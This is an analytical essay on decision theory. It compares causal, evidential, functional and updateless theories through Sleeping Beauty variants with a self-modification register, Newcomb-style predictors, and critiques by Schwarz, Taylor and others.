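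They next consider Dai's first version of UDT, which chooses each response separately and can fail to coordinate with itself. In their example, an agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenters then erase her memory of the choice, tell her that this is her second turn, and ask her to press again. She gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If she thinks she probably presses red on the other turn, she presses red on this one. Such an agent would pay up to $5 beforehand for a rule that makes her press green both times. If she could not tell the two turns apart, she would press green without such a rule.

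A second theorem removes this problem by assuming that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its separate responses also looks at least as good to her. Demski and colleagues concede that this comes close to assuming that she trusts herself. Their third theorem replaces it with more detailed assumptions:

- Each modification fixes the agent's response to exactly one observation, which must differ from the one she is responding to now, and it cannot force further modifications.
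- Modifying herself is worth the same as pretending to, given that she would make the forced response anyway.
- She expects a future choice of the best response to turn out at least as well as the best response she can now name.
- She is certain that the response she will later choose by itself is also the one that fits best with what she should do now.
- She is certain that she will follow this version of UDT, though she need not know what it will tell her to do.

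Under these assumptions, she has no reason to force a particular response on her later self, because her later self will choose the best response anyway and forcing one cannot do better. The button game violates the fourth assumption, because red can look best when each turn is considered alone, even though choosing green on both turns is best.

Demski and colleagues call the restrictions on self-modification severe. They also consider the third assumption rather strong, comparing it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Another limitation is that every calculation uses the agent's original probabilities, which may be nearly arbitrary if the agent has limited computing power. They do not yet have a theorem for such an agent.

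The first assumption also matters for Beauty. If she gets the researchers' offer when she wakes and cannot tell Monday from Tuesday, a change she makes to herself on Monday might alter how she responds to the same offer on Tuesday. The third theorem does not cover such changes.

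## Self-modification at a waking, or Cyborg Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday, a CDT halfer would pay up to 4.5 for a rule that makes her decline Bet A. The rule's value to her is less clear if she can adopt it only after waking. Searches for a text called "Cyborg Sleeping Beauty" found none, so the puzzle below and all its figures are this report's reconstruction. An obscure forum post may still exist, since *Sleeping Beauty as a Mind Killer* counts 161 posts about Sleeping Beauty on LessWrong alone. The most similar puzzle in *Some Variants of Sleeping Beauty* is Sleeping Mary, in which a drug makes Beauty colour-blind just before her second waking. The drug changes what she can see but not how she decides, and she does not choose whether to take it.

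In the reconstruction, Beauty has an implant with a register that can hold a rule such as "decline Bet A". The register is empty on Sunday. At each waking she can read it, write a rule or overwrite the existing one, and choose whether a new rule starts that day or at the next waking. The rule then controls her choices until she overwrites it. The researchers offer Bet A at every waking, and she knows all of this in advance.

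### When the drug also empties the register

A full reset, such as the one in *Iterated Sleeping Beauty and Copied Minds*, returns Beauty to her original state of mind at every waking. Any change she makes to herself on Monday is gone by Tuesday, so modifying herself to decline from today onward does no more than declining today.

Each theory therefore evaluates the rule as it evaluates the act. A CDT halfer values accepting Bet A at +0.5 and writing "decline" at 0, so she leaves the register empty. On Sunday she would have paid 4.5 to adopt the rule, but now she would want at least 0.5 in compensation for adopting it. Her theory and her credence in Heads haven't changed, but a rule adopted on Sunday covers both Tails wakings, while one adopted now covers only today's. An EDT halfer takes writing "decline" as evidence that she also writes it on the other day, so she values it at 0, the same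 as declining. With a full reset, the register tests nothing beyond what the plain bet already tests.

The same is true of beliefs in the Wednesday problem, where the drug cancels any plan Beauty makes on Monday after Tails. Schwarz notes that a milder reset might restore only some of her beliefs, in which case she would have to consider how Monday's plan would affect her on Tuesday.

### When the register survives

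A memory-only reset is mild in this way. Suppose a CDT halfer wakes and finds the register empty. She expects that at any other waking she accepts the bet and writes nothing, so an empty register is no clue to the day. She gives Heads-Monday a credence of 1/2 and each of the two Tails wakings 1/4. She counts only payoffs from now on, because if it is Tuesday she can no longer affect what she did on Monday. Accepting and writing nothing is then worth

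> 1/2 × 11 − 1/4 × 20 − 1/4 × 10 = −2

The 20 is there because on Tails-Monday she would lose 10 today and another 10 tomorrow. She has four options:

| | Write nothing | Write "decline" for later |
|---|---|---|
| Accept today | −2 | +0.5 |
| Decline today | −2.5 | 0 |

Accepting today raises her total by 0.5 whatever she writes, and writing "decline" raises it by 2.5 whatever she does today. So she accepts today and writes "decline" for later.

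Accepting on Monday and declining on Tuesday is also the best plan as judged on Sunday. It is worth 11/2 − 10/2 = +0.5, compared with 0 for always declining and −4.5 for always accepting.

But her calculation allowed for finding the register empty on Tuesday, which cannot happen if she adopts the plan and always writes in an empty register. Today must then be Monday. A thirder or a double halfer who knows that it is Monday gives Heads 1/2, and the plan is again worth 1/2 × 11 − 1/2 × 10 = +0.5. The total happens to be the same, although half of the expected loss previously came from the possibility that it was already Tuesday. A Lewisian halfer now gives Heads 2/3. She values the plan at +4, which is too high, but she makes the same choice.

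An EDT agent treats her plan as evidence about which day it is. If she is someone who writes in an empty register, she would have filled it on any earlier waking, so finding it empty means this is her first. Accepting now is also not evidence that she will accept on Tuesday, because the register will then hold "decline". She too values the plan at +0.5. A UDT agent finds the same plan by comparing policies, and an FDT agent finds it by choosing what her decision procedure outputs for an empty register. All four theories endorse the plan.

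In this game, the register is useful as a memory, and it does not have to control Beauty to have this effect. A slip of paper with "I have been here" written on it would work just as well, because after reading it she would know that it was Tuesday, that the coin had landed Tails, and that she should decline.

This explains why even agents who handle Bet A correctly would pay for a register on Sunday. A rule that declines the bet is worth nothing to an agent who would decline it anyway, but a readable register is worth 0.5 to her because it lets her bet only on Monday. The register is worth 5 to the CDT halfer, of which 4.5 comes from correcting her mistake and 0.5 from the information. With a register, the absent-minded driver could drive past the first exit, write "exit" and collect 4, whereas the best he can expect without one is 4/3.

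A rule that controls Beauty is less useful if she cannot read it. Suppose she cannot see the register or overwrite the first rule she puts there, so on Tuesday she deliberates as usual but the rule determines what she does. An EDT thirder still gives Tails 2/3, since she cannot use an unreadable register to work out the day. She values the plan at 1/3 × 11 − 2/3 × 10 = −3 and declines, although on Sunday the plan was worth +0.5. She would still accept the plan under the other three combinations of theory and credence. Self-modification alone therefore does not correct the EDT thirder's old error, and she also needs the memory.

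### What kind of forgetting remains

Game theorists discussed a version of this problem in the 1990s. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) repeat their complaint that the usual model of decisions with imperfect recall is ambiguous, partly because it doesn't specify whether a player can change her strategy partway through. This makes no difference to a player who remembers everything, but it can be crucial to one who forgets. Halpern objected in 1997 that if a player can switch strategies and always knows which one she is using, she can act differently at two points that she supposedly cannot tell apart. The model then misdescribes what she knows. Beauty's register creates the same difficulty, because the rule she is following is evidence of what she did earlier.

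*Conditional Recall* (2025) models the opposite device, a technology that lets a player forget. Using it can leave her unable to distinguish situations she could previously tell apart, but it never helps her distinguish situations that already looked the same. A register, by contrast, lets Beauty tell Monday from Tuesday, provided that she writes in it.

That condition matters because there are several ways to forget. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) calls a player absent-minded if she can reach the same information set twice in one play of the game, so that she loses track even of how many moves she has made. A player with *A-loss recall* forgets only which act she chose. If the register stamped every waking automatically, Beauty would have A-loss recall, because she would know that it was Tuesday but might not know whether she had accepted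 the bet on Monday. She would no longer be absent-minded because, as *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) explains, a player who knows how many actions have taken place can tell apart any two points on the same path.

According to *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016), a player with A-loss recall who chooses the best act at each information set also follows the best policy overall, which isn't guaranteed for players with other kinds of imperfect recall. An automatic stamp would therefore be enough to make CDT follow the ex ante optimal policy here.

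When writing is optional, Beauty can still fail to find the best plan. Suppose a CDT thirder expects to decline at every waking and write nothing. She finds the register empty and gives each of the three possible wakings a credence of 1/3. Accepting today is worth −3 whatever she writes, and writing "decline" would change nothing, since she expects to decline anyway. She has no reason to start using the register, so she gets 0 instead of +0.5. The CDT halfer found the better plan only because she was about to make a mistake that the register could prevent. Conitzer's theorem about thirders does not apply here, because what Beauty writes on Monday changes what she knows on Tuesday, so the game is not additive. An EDT agent avoids this failure because she considers what would happen if she wrote in the register whenever she found it empty.

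### A register that sometimes fails

The two kinds of reset are the ends of a scale. Suppose that the drug leaves the register intact with probability s and otherwise empties it. If Beauty accepts Bet A and writes "decline" whenever she finds the register empty, her plan is worth the following on Sunday:

> 1/2 × 11 − 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × (1 − s) × 10 = 5s − 4.5

This rises from −4.5 (full reset) to +0.5 (memory-only reset) and is zero when s is 90%. Each agent has a reliability threshold above which she prefers the plan to declining the bet.

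| | Chance of survival she requires |
|---|---|
| CDT halfer (double halfer) | none |
| CDT thirder who expects to write in an empty register | above 90% |
| EDT halfer (double halfer) | above 90% |
| EDT thirder | above about 97% |
| FDT or UDT agent | above 90% |

The CDT halfer has no minimum because she considers only today's bet, which is worth +0.5 to her however unreliable the register is. The EDT thirder requires more than the others because she counts the second loss twice, as she does with the plain bets.

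Even if the register survives 85% of the time, the original disagreement about Bet A returns. The CDT halfer follows a plan worth −0.25, and the others decline the bet. Whether self-modification solves Beauty's problem therefore depends on how much of the modification survives the drug.

### A predictor that reads the register

A predictor can give Beauty a reason to write a rule she does not intend to follow. Suppose there is no coin and she wakes on both days. On Monday she sees no boxes but can write in the register. That night a predictor reads it and puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if the rule is "one-box", and otherwise leaves the box empty. The drug erases her memory of Monday but does not change the register. On Tuesday she finds the opaque box beside a transparent one holding $1,000, so she knows it is Tuesday.

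Her best plan is to write "one-box" on Monday, then overwrite it on Tuesday and take both boxes, for $1,001,000. All four theories recommend this, including the three that one-box in Newcomb's problem:

- A CDT agent writes "one-box" because doing so causes the predictor to fill the box. On Tuesday she takes both boxes, as she always does.
- An EDT agent can read on Tuesday that the rule was "one-box", so she already knows that the opaque box is full. Taking both boxes is no longer evidence that it is empty.
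- An FDT agent sees that the predictor never modelled her decision on Tuesday, so the contents of the box do not depend on what her procedure outputs then.
- A UDT agent compares whole policies, and this one pays the most.

The trick works only if Beauty can treat the two days differently. If the days looked alike, the register were unreadable, and every rule took effect immediately, she would write the same rule on both days. She would then face the trial-waking version of Newcomb's problem, where all four theories recommend one-boxing.

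The blog post *Newcomb's Paradox* (2012) similarly distinguishes a predictor whom someone could fool with blog posts from one who has simulated every atom in the universe. It argues that with the second predictor, asking how many boxes you should choose makes no sense, because the matter is already decided. That doesn't seem to follow, because Beauty still has to deliberate on Tuesday, and such a predictor is right only because it foresees where her deliberation will end.

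*Notes on can you control the past* explains the difference better, along the lines of FDT's two calculators. A person's decision algorithm is only a small part of her, and a predictor who reasons accurately about its output is running it, even without simulating the rest of her. A predictor who only reads the register relies instead on a sentence that Beauty wrote on Monday and can replace on Tuesday.

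### A predictor that forecasts the act

Suppose instead that on Monday night the predictor perfectly predicts what Beauty will do on Tuesday, and fills the opaque box only if she will take that box alone. If she writes "one-box" intending to overwrite it, the predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. Her payoff now depends on her decision theory, unless she can lock the register on Monday to prevent herself from overwriting the rule.

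| | Predictor reads the register | Predictor forecasts the act, no lock | Predictor forecasts the act, lock available |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| EDT | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| FDT or UDT | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Without a lock, a CDT agent knows on Monday that she will take both boxes on Tuesday whatever she writes in the register, so writing in it can't help her. With a lock, she can commit to one-boxing before the forecast is made, which is worth $999,000 to her, the same as modifying herself before the brain scan. If the forecast were made on Sunday, she would get only $1,000, as "son of CDT" does when the scan is early. The other agents one-box on Tuesday even without a lock.

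An EDT agent also needs the lock if both boxes are transparent. On seeing a full box, she would take both, so a predictor who foresees this leaves that box empty and she gets $1,000. On Monday, before she has seen the boxes, locking in "one-box" is evidence that the box will be full, so she too would pay up to $999,000 for it. An FDT or UDT agent takes only the full box without needing the lock.

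With opaque boxes, the choice of theory affects Beauty's winnings in only one column of the table. A CDT agent can win $1,001,000, $1,000 or $1,000,000, depending on what the predictor examines and whether she can bind herself. We can't tell which amount she gets if the story mentions only "a reliable predictor" and "a change to her decision rule".

Beauty herself may not know which kind of predictor she faces. Suppose she wrote "one-box" on Monday, has no lock, and gives a credence of k to its being the kind that forecasts her act. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 with either kind of predictor. For an agent who follows EDT, FDT or UDT, taking both is worth

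> (1 − k) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

She therefore takes one box whenever k is above 0.1%, while a CDT agent takes both for any k. A long record of correct predictions might not help Beauty estimate k, because if earlier players all did what they had written, both kinds of predictor would have been right every time. She would learn more from a player who wrote "one-box" and then took both. That player would have found the opaque box full if the predictor had only read the register, and empty if it had forecast the act.

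## Judging what a result shows

When a predictor forecasts Beauty's act and she has no lock on her register, a CDT agent leaves with $1,000 and agents who follow the other theories leave with $1,000,000. A critic may call this a refutation of CDT, while a causal theorist may say the game was rigged against the CDT agent. They agree about the payoffs and what CDT recommends, but disagree about what a decision theory should achieve.

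### Three standards

A theory can fail by leading an agent to a policy with a lower ex ante payoff than another available to her, by exposing her to a Dutch book, or by recommending the wrong act given everything she now knows. The same result may count against a theory by one of these standards but not by another.

| Result | Lower ex ante payoff? | Sure loss? | Wrong act now? |
|---|---|---|---|
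| CDT halfer accepts Bet A | Yes, by 4.5 | Yes, if a bookmaker adds a bet on Sunday | No by CDT, yes by EDT |
| EDT thirder declines Bet B | Yes, by 5 | No, unless a bookmaker offers her the other side | No by EDT, yes by CDT |
| CDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem | Yes, by $979,000 | No | No by CDT, yes by EDT |
| CDT or EDT agent refuses to pay in Sleeping Counterfact | Yes, by $25 | No | No by either |
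| UDT agent pays in Sleeping Counterfact | No | No, judged on Sunday | Yes by both |

A sure loss is harder to explain away than a low average because it does not depend on any probability. People who disagree about how often the coin lands Heads can still agree that losing 1 on Heads and 7 on Tails is worse than declining every bet. But many costly mistakes involve no sure loss. A two-boxer always gains at least $1,000, and an EDT thirder can turn down Bet B every time without losing anything.

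Whether a loss is sure also depends on when we assess it. On Sunday, a UDT agent who plans to pay in Sleeping Counterfact may still win $250, but once the researchers have asked her for money, she is certain to lose $200.

Yudkowsky and Soares judge theories mainly by how much utility their followers achieve. The philosopher William MacAskill objects in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that this criterion is underspecified. A different problem is that we need a decision theory to fill in the last column of the table. A CDT agent always chooses correctly if we judge her present act by its expected effects, just as a UDT agent always follows the policy that looked best at the start.

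### Why aren't two-boxers rich?

The best-known argument for the ex ante standard is the taunt "If two-boxers are so rational, why aren't they rich?" Suppose 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers play Newcomb's problem against a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

| | With a full box | With an empty box | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get nothing | $990,000 |
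| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers leave with far more money on average. But whether the opaque box is full or empty, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers with the same box. A causal theorist therefore replies that the predictor gave one-boxers better options and that they chose badly. A friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted you to leave with as much money as possible would always tell you to take both.

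A one-boxer can answer that the comparison within each column ignores how people come to be in that column, because almost everyone who takes one box finds it full. A causal theorist knows this but denies that it matters, since taking one box does not cause the box to be full. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, still describe the right answer to Newcomb's problem as controversial. They also note that a one-boxer need not accept EDT, since FDT recommends one-boxing for a different reason.

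Another argument for the ex ante standard is that people who follow a good theory should not have reason to abandon it. A CDT agent who expects a brain scan would pay up to $979,000 beforehand to become a one-boxer, so she herself judges that she would be better off following a different theory. Carlsmith's example of a predictor who pays people to believe that Paris is in Ohio shows the weakness of this argument, because a large enough payment can make it rational to turn oneself into almost anything, including someone who is badly mistaken.

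Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases by comparing theories only on "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the dilemma. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that decision theorists interpret "depends" differently. An evidential theorist will say that anything the agent's behaviour is evidence for depends on that behaviour. A causal theorist will say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends partly on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz sees no neutral definition of fairness on which FDT always does best.

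Carlsmith's own case against CDT does not rely on who ends up richer. Two copies of a deterministic program, given the same inputs, must each either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. CDT recommends taking the $1,000, because neither copy can influence the other. But the copies cannot choose differently from each other, so either both get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. Carlsmith thinks that sending the money is the right act at the moment of choice, not merely something the copies should have committed to earlier.

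This is a better argument against CDT than the taunt, because it concerns the act now available. A causal theorist can still reply that each copy should hold the other's choice fixed, since it cannot affect that choice. The two sides then disagree about whether an agent may compare her options using combinations of choices she knows are impossible, as they did over the non-additive Dutch book against CDT thirders.

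### Whether an agent must answer for a sequence of choices

A Dutch book against Beauty usually involves several choices, each of which looks reasonable when she makes it. Arif Ahmed argues in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* that a causal theorist cannot excuse the combined result by saying that each choice looked reasonable. The simplest argument for two-boxing relies on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed holds that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts.

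His example, Newcomb Insurance, appears in Schwarz's reply, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. An agent faces Newcomb's problem with an empty transparent box and an opaque box that contains $100 if the predictor expected her to one-box. Before she sees the contents, she must also bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

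| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

The agent is almost certain that the predictor is right, so she will later bet "right". If she also expects to one-box, the opaque box almost certainly contains $100. Since she will bet "right", one-boxing gets her $125 and two-boxing only $25, so CDT allows her to one-box and then bet "right". Yet two-boxing and betting "wrong" would pay $50 more than this, whatever the predictor expected.

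Schwarz accepts that CDT violates Ahmed's principle for sequences but denies that this is a fault. At the first stage the agent cannot directly control how she will bet at the second, and at the second she cannot change which boxes she took. Schwarz therefore thinks she should treat her future acts like those of another person. Her two stages are like two prisoners who both defect, who could have done better together, though neither could have brought that about alone.

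A drawback of this defence is that CDT's advice depends on whether the agent makes her two choices together or one after the other, even if she learns nothing in between. Schwarz accepts this too, because the agent controls both choices only if she makes them together.

Newcomb Insurance does little to support the ex ante standard as a test of sequences, because the sequence that violates Ahmed's principle is also the most profitable. If the predictor is right, one-boxing and betting "right" pays $125, and the other three sequences pay $75, $25 and −$25. The agent could have done better given what the predictor did, but an evidential theorist would have advised her to plan exactly what she did.

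The case for excusing Beauty is in one way stronger. Schwarz would expect an agent's plans and actions to agree if her aims stayed the same and she revised her beliefs by the ordinary rule, which is why Newcomb Insurance is puzzling. He mentions the absent-minded driver as someone whose beliefs change in a way that breaks this agreement, and Beauty's drug has the same effect. A causal theorist can therefore attribute her Dutch books to the drug, as Schwarz in effect did for the CDT halfer in 2008. But Beauty also knows on Sunday exactly how the drug will affect her, so a sure loss still shows that her rule is a bad one to take into the experiment.

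### Schwarz's objections to FDT

Schwarz wrote *On Functional Decision Theory* after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. He considers some of FDT's recommendations insane. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and knows she will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. As in the earlier blackmail case, FDT tells her to refuse if the blackmailer predicts reliably enough. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, that means he makes fewer than about one mistake in a million.

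*Reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* gives a more vivid example. An agent must take one of two boxes, and she can see a live bomb in the left box. Omega put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right box, and its predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor. FDT recommends taking the left box.

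If taking the right box costs $100, an agent whose policy is to take the left box saves $100 in almost every case and finds the bomb there in one case out of 10²⁴. This policy is better by the ex ante standard unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. But if we judge only the act available to her once she faces the bomb, taking the left box means burning to death to save $100.

A defender of FDT can say that we should judge a policy by the probabilities that define the problem, and that critics look only at a case those probabilities make almost impossible. This is a good reply to the claim that FDT agents do badly on average, but it doesn't help the agent who is looking at the bomb.

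A commenter called dxu, quoted by one of Schwarz's readers, tries to help the blackmailed agent by denying that she knows she is real. She might be only a hypothetical version of the agent, whose answer determines whether the blackmail ever happens. Schwarz replies that he is certain he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. This seems right unless the predictor runs a conscious simulation of the agent. In that case she has ordinary self-locating uncertainty, and even CDT may tell her to refuse.

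Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict on blackmail from neutral premises. His Procreation example is harder for FDT to accommodate. In it, someone knows that having children would make her miserable, but she would still rather be miserable than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, she might never have been born, so FDT recommends that she have them.

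Suppose her life is worth 10 to her with children and 30 without, and never existing is worth 0. If r is the probability that her father's choice depended on the same procedure as hers, FDT values having children at 10 and not having them at 30(1 − r), so she has children if r is above 2/3. A CDT agent with the same father would remain childless and have a life worth 30.

*Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* quotes a reply by Heighn, a defender of FDT, who argues that the comparison is unfair. The father follows FDT whichever theory his daughter follows, so the problem puts only FDT agents at a disadvantage. If each agent's father had followed the agent's own theory, the CDT agent would often not have been born. With the figures above and r greater than 2/3, she would do worse on average than the FDT agent.

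Heighn's version restores FDT's advantage but doesn't remove the oddity that Schwarz noticed. The father has already made his choice, and the daughter's own character didn't influence it. So in Procreation, FDT does not recommend the act with the best effects, and it is not the best decision rule for her to have now. This problem does not arise for Beauty in the usual variants, because only Beauty herself and predictions of what she will do depend on her decision procedure.

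Schwarz also denies that we need FDT to build agents who cooperate. In his version of the twins' dilemma, each twin gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Suppose each twin cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own. If the other stays silent, their sentences total two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is then the dominant act, so CDT recommends it.

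However, changing what an agent cares about will not stop a CDT halfer from accepting Bet A. She already cares equally about her winnings on both days, and she accepts the bet because she cannot affect the other day's choice. Such a change also does not help in Newcomb's problem, although Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

### Supposing that a program gives a different output

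The objections so far depend on knowing what FDT recommends. To work this out, an agent must suppose that her decision procedure gives a certain output, even though this may be logically impossible. Schwarz argues that we have no good model of such a supposition. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT agents did the same, they could conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, but they could also conclude that it would contain a million dollars, or that it would contain a round square.

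He also asks whether an agent who imagines FDT giving a different output for one problem should hold its output for another problem fixed or imagine that it changes too. The answer affects the value of paying in the version of Sleeping Counterfact with a white room and a black room. Suppose Beauty refuses in the black room. Paying in the white room is worth −$50 if she holds that refusal fixed, and +$25 if she supposes it would change too. FDT gives no verdict until somebody decides which supposition is correct.

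In *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (2026), Jessica Taylor, posting as jessicata, goes further and argues that there is no correct answer to find. She calls the suppositions that FDT needs "computational logical counterfactuals", such as the supposition that a certain program outputs "two-box" on a certain input when it in fact outputs "one-box". In the mathematical theories Taylor works with, which are strong enough to prove what a program outputs whenever it stops, this supposition contradicts something provable.

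Yudkowsky and Soares treat the lack of a method for handling these suppositions as a large open problem, but in one place they describe the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Taylor argues that the problem is both difficult and philosophical, and she thinks it is not even well posed. If computational logical counterfactuals do not exist, as she claims, then FDT is ill-defined rather than incomplete. Her argument concerns the specific formula in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, and she does not extend it to UDT, Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, or versions of EDT that condition on logical facts.

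Defenders of FDT have conceded part of this. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that argues for the theory, acknowledges that every known formulation needs a notion of similarity and an account of suppositions with logically impossible antecedents. But a defender can argue that other theories have the same problem. In *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a robot takes an hour to deliver a pizza. The customer says another route would have taken 15 minutes, and the robot answers that that route would have taken six hours. Nobody can check, because the robot did not take it. If the robot is deterministic, taking the other route was also logically impossible.

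The story shows that anyone who evaluates a deterministic agent's unchosen options must reason from impossible suppositions, at least if the supposition covers the agent's whole program, but it doesn't show that all such suppositions are equally obscure. We can estimate how long the shorter route takes by sending another vehicle along it. A causal theorist can then suppose that the robot turned left without asking what else would be true if its program were different, whereas an FDT agent has to ask that. In toy models such as modal UDT, limits on what a deterministic agent can prove give it a definite set of "possible" acts, but these models do not yet provide a general account.

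Taylor's objection is less serious for the simplest puzzles. When Beauty wakes in the same state of mind on Monday and Tuesday, her choices match by stipulation, and any plausible account of dependence must respect that. For such cases, Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act. This avoids supposing something impossible, because some people are of that kind and others are not. In puzzles with different rooms or imperfect predictors, however, the author has to assume how the choices depend on each other or how the predictions depend on them, and FDT's verdict is no better supported than that assumption.

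Even a complete account of dependence would leave some choices open. In *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma*, loops (2026) imagines 1,000 identical deterministic agents who can each pay $1 to volunteer. If at least one volunteers, everyone who declined gets $1,000,000. If nothing distinguishes the agents, they all do the same thing, so they should all decline. If each agent instead sees her own serial number, the best policy is for exactly one to volunteer, for an average gain of almost $999,000. But there are 1,000 such policies, and FDT as published does not specify how to choose among them. The version of FDT that sets one act at a time may not find any of them, and loops believes agents using it would never volunteer.

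Beauty could face a similar tie in Three Awakenings. If her room had a different colour each day, she could earn $300 by pressing Right in exactly one room. Three policies do this equally well, and she gets the $300 only if she follows the same one every day. A fixed rule such as "take the first colour in alphabetical order" would break the tie, but it is an addition to the theory.

### Objections to updateless choice

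To a critic, UDT's most obvious fault is that it tells an agent to pay for benefits she knows she will never receive. In Sleeping Counterfact, Beauty pays $200 after the coin lands Tails because she would have received $250 if it had landed Heads, even though paying at that point helps nobody.

A defender can reply that the ability to pay made the policy valuable on Sunday, and that an agent who refuses to update in this sense can still learn. A UDT agent can choose a policy that responds to evidence in detail. For example, she takes an umbrella when rain is forecast, because that policy is best by her original probabilities. She differs from other agents only when someone's behaviour depends on how she would respond to evidence she might not have received, as the predictor's does in Counterfactual Mugging and Sleeping Counterfact.

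This explains why a UDT agent's behaviour is coherent, but not why she should still care about Sunday's average when she knows which way the coin landed. Her choice is justified if we judge it ex ante, but not if we judge it as an act available to her now. UDT's verdict is an advantage for someone who wants an agent that never needs to bind itself in advance, but it is hard to accept for someone who wants advice about the situation at hand.

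The choice of prior is a more practical difficulty. If Beauty's original probability for Heads is p, paying in Sleeping Counterfact is worth

> 250p − 200(1 − p) = 450p − 200

which is positive only if p is above 4/9. An agent who starts with 40% therefore refuses. If she later examines the coin and finds that it is fair, her policy can take this into account, and she pays. But evidence cannot correct every odd feature of a prior.

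Suppose that Beauty's prior also includes a rival predictor who tosses a fair coin, never asks for money, and on Heads gives her $250 if she *would* refuse a request from the usual one. Let u be her original probability for the usual predictor and v her probability for the rival. A policy of paying gains her $25 in the first case and costs her $125 in the second, so its advantage over refusing is

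> 25u − 125v

A UDT agent refuses if v is more than a fifth of u. She refuses even when she faces the usual predictor and is certain that the rival does not exist. An agent who updated on which predictor she had met, but not on the coin, would pay. UDT therefore needs an account of which prior an agent should use, because the one she happened to start with can still determine her behaviour after she has ruled out possibilities it included.

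Mathematical facts raise the same question. A predictor could use a distant digit of π instead of a coin. An agent who had not yet calculated the digit might give "even" a probability of 1/2 and agree to pay if it was odd. An agent with a faster computer would have known the digit from the start and refused. It is unclear how much mathematical knowledge the original probabilities should reflect.

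When several updateless agents interact, their priors can also lead them into conflict. Suppose A can take $10 from B, and B can then spend $5 to make A lose $20. If A can predict that B is sure to retaliate, A leaves the money alone. If B can predict that A will take the money whatever B does, B gains nothing from a policy of retaliating. Each policy makes sense for an agent who expects the other to give way. If both expect this, A takes the money and B retaliates, so A loses $10 overall and B loses $15. Beauty avoids this only because the other players in her puzzles are her own later selves or predictors whose behaviour is specified in the puzzle.

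Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, has described a case in which its followers do worse than CDT agents. A population consists mostly of agents who cooperate with others like themselves, along with a few CDT agents. Chance pairs them for a single prisoner's dilemma, and nobody can tell which kind of partner she has. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 2 each, and that a defector paired with a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If a proportion c of the population follows CDT, the average payoffs are

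> UDT agent: 3(1 − c)
>
> CDT agent: 5(1 − c) + 2c

When CDT agents make up 10% of the population, a UDT agent gets 2.7 and a CDT agent gets 4.7. The UDT agents would do worse by defecting, because they all decide alike and would get only 2 each. They stop cooperating only if CDT agents make up more than a third of the population.

The payoffs in this case depend only on what the players do, so it is not obviously unfair in the way that punishing people for following a named theory is. The taunt about wealth now applies to UDT, because here the CDT agents are richer. A UDT defender can answer that they are richer only because others cooperate, and that a population of only CDT agents would get 2 each. But a causal theorist said much the same about one-boxers, who are richer because the predictor gives them a full box. Anyone who rejects that excuse in Newcomb's problem needs a reason to accept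 it here.

### Judging acts and designing agents

Much of the dispute comes from treating three questions as one: what it is rational for an agent to do now, what kind of agent she would turn herself into, and what kind of agent someone would build. For example, in *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, one writer holds that a decision theory concerns wise and sensible decisions, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. The response is that this wins the argument by definition.

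The questions have different answers, although the definition doesn't settle which theory is right. The CDT agent described earlier faces one predictor that scanned her on Saturday and another that will scan her after she changes her rule on Sunday. When the time comes to choose, under CDT, she should take both boxes each time. An engineer who built her before either scan would make her one-box each time, for $2,000,000. If she changes herself on Sunday, she will one-box only against the later predictor and receive $1,001,000.

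Schwarz accepts the engineer's question as reasonable but doesn't think the answer tells us which acts are rational. The answer also depends on which other agents are in the population. In Dai's population, an engineer adding a single agent would build one that follows CDT, because it would earn 4.7 instead of 2.7. If every engineer reasoned this way, all the agents would earn 2. The engineers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma of their own. The rule "build whatever does best" can't settle the dispute between CDT and its rivals, because the engineers first have to decide whether to treat one another's choices as fixed.

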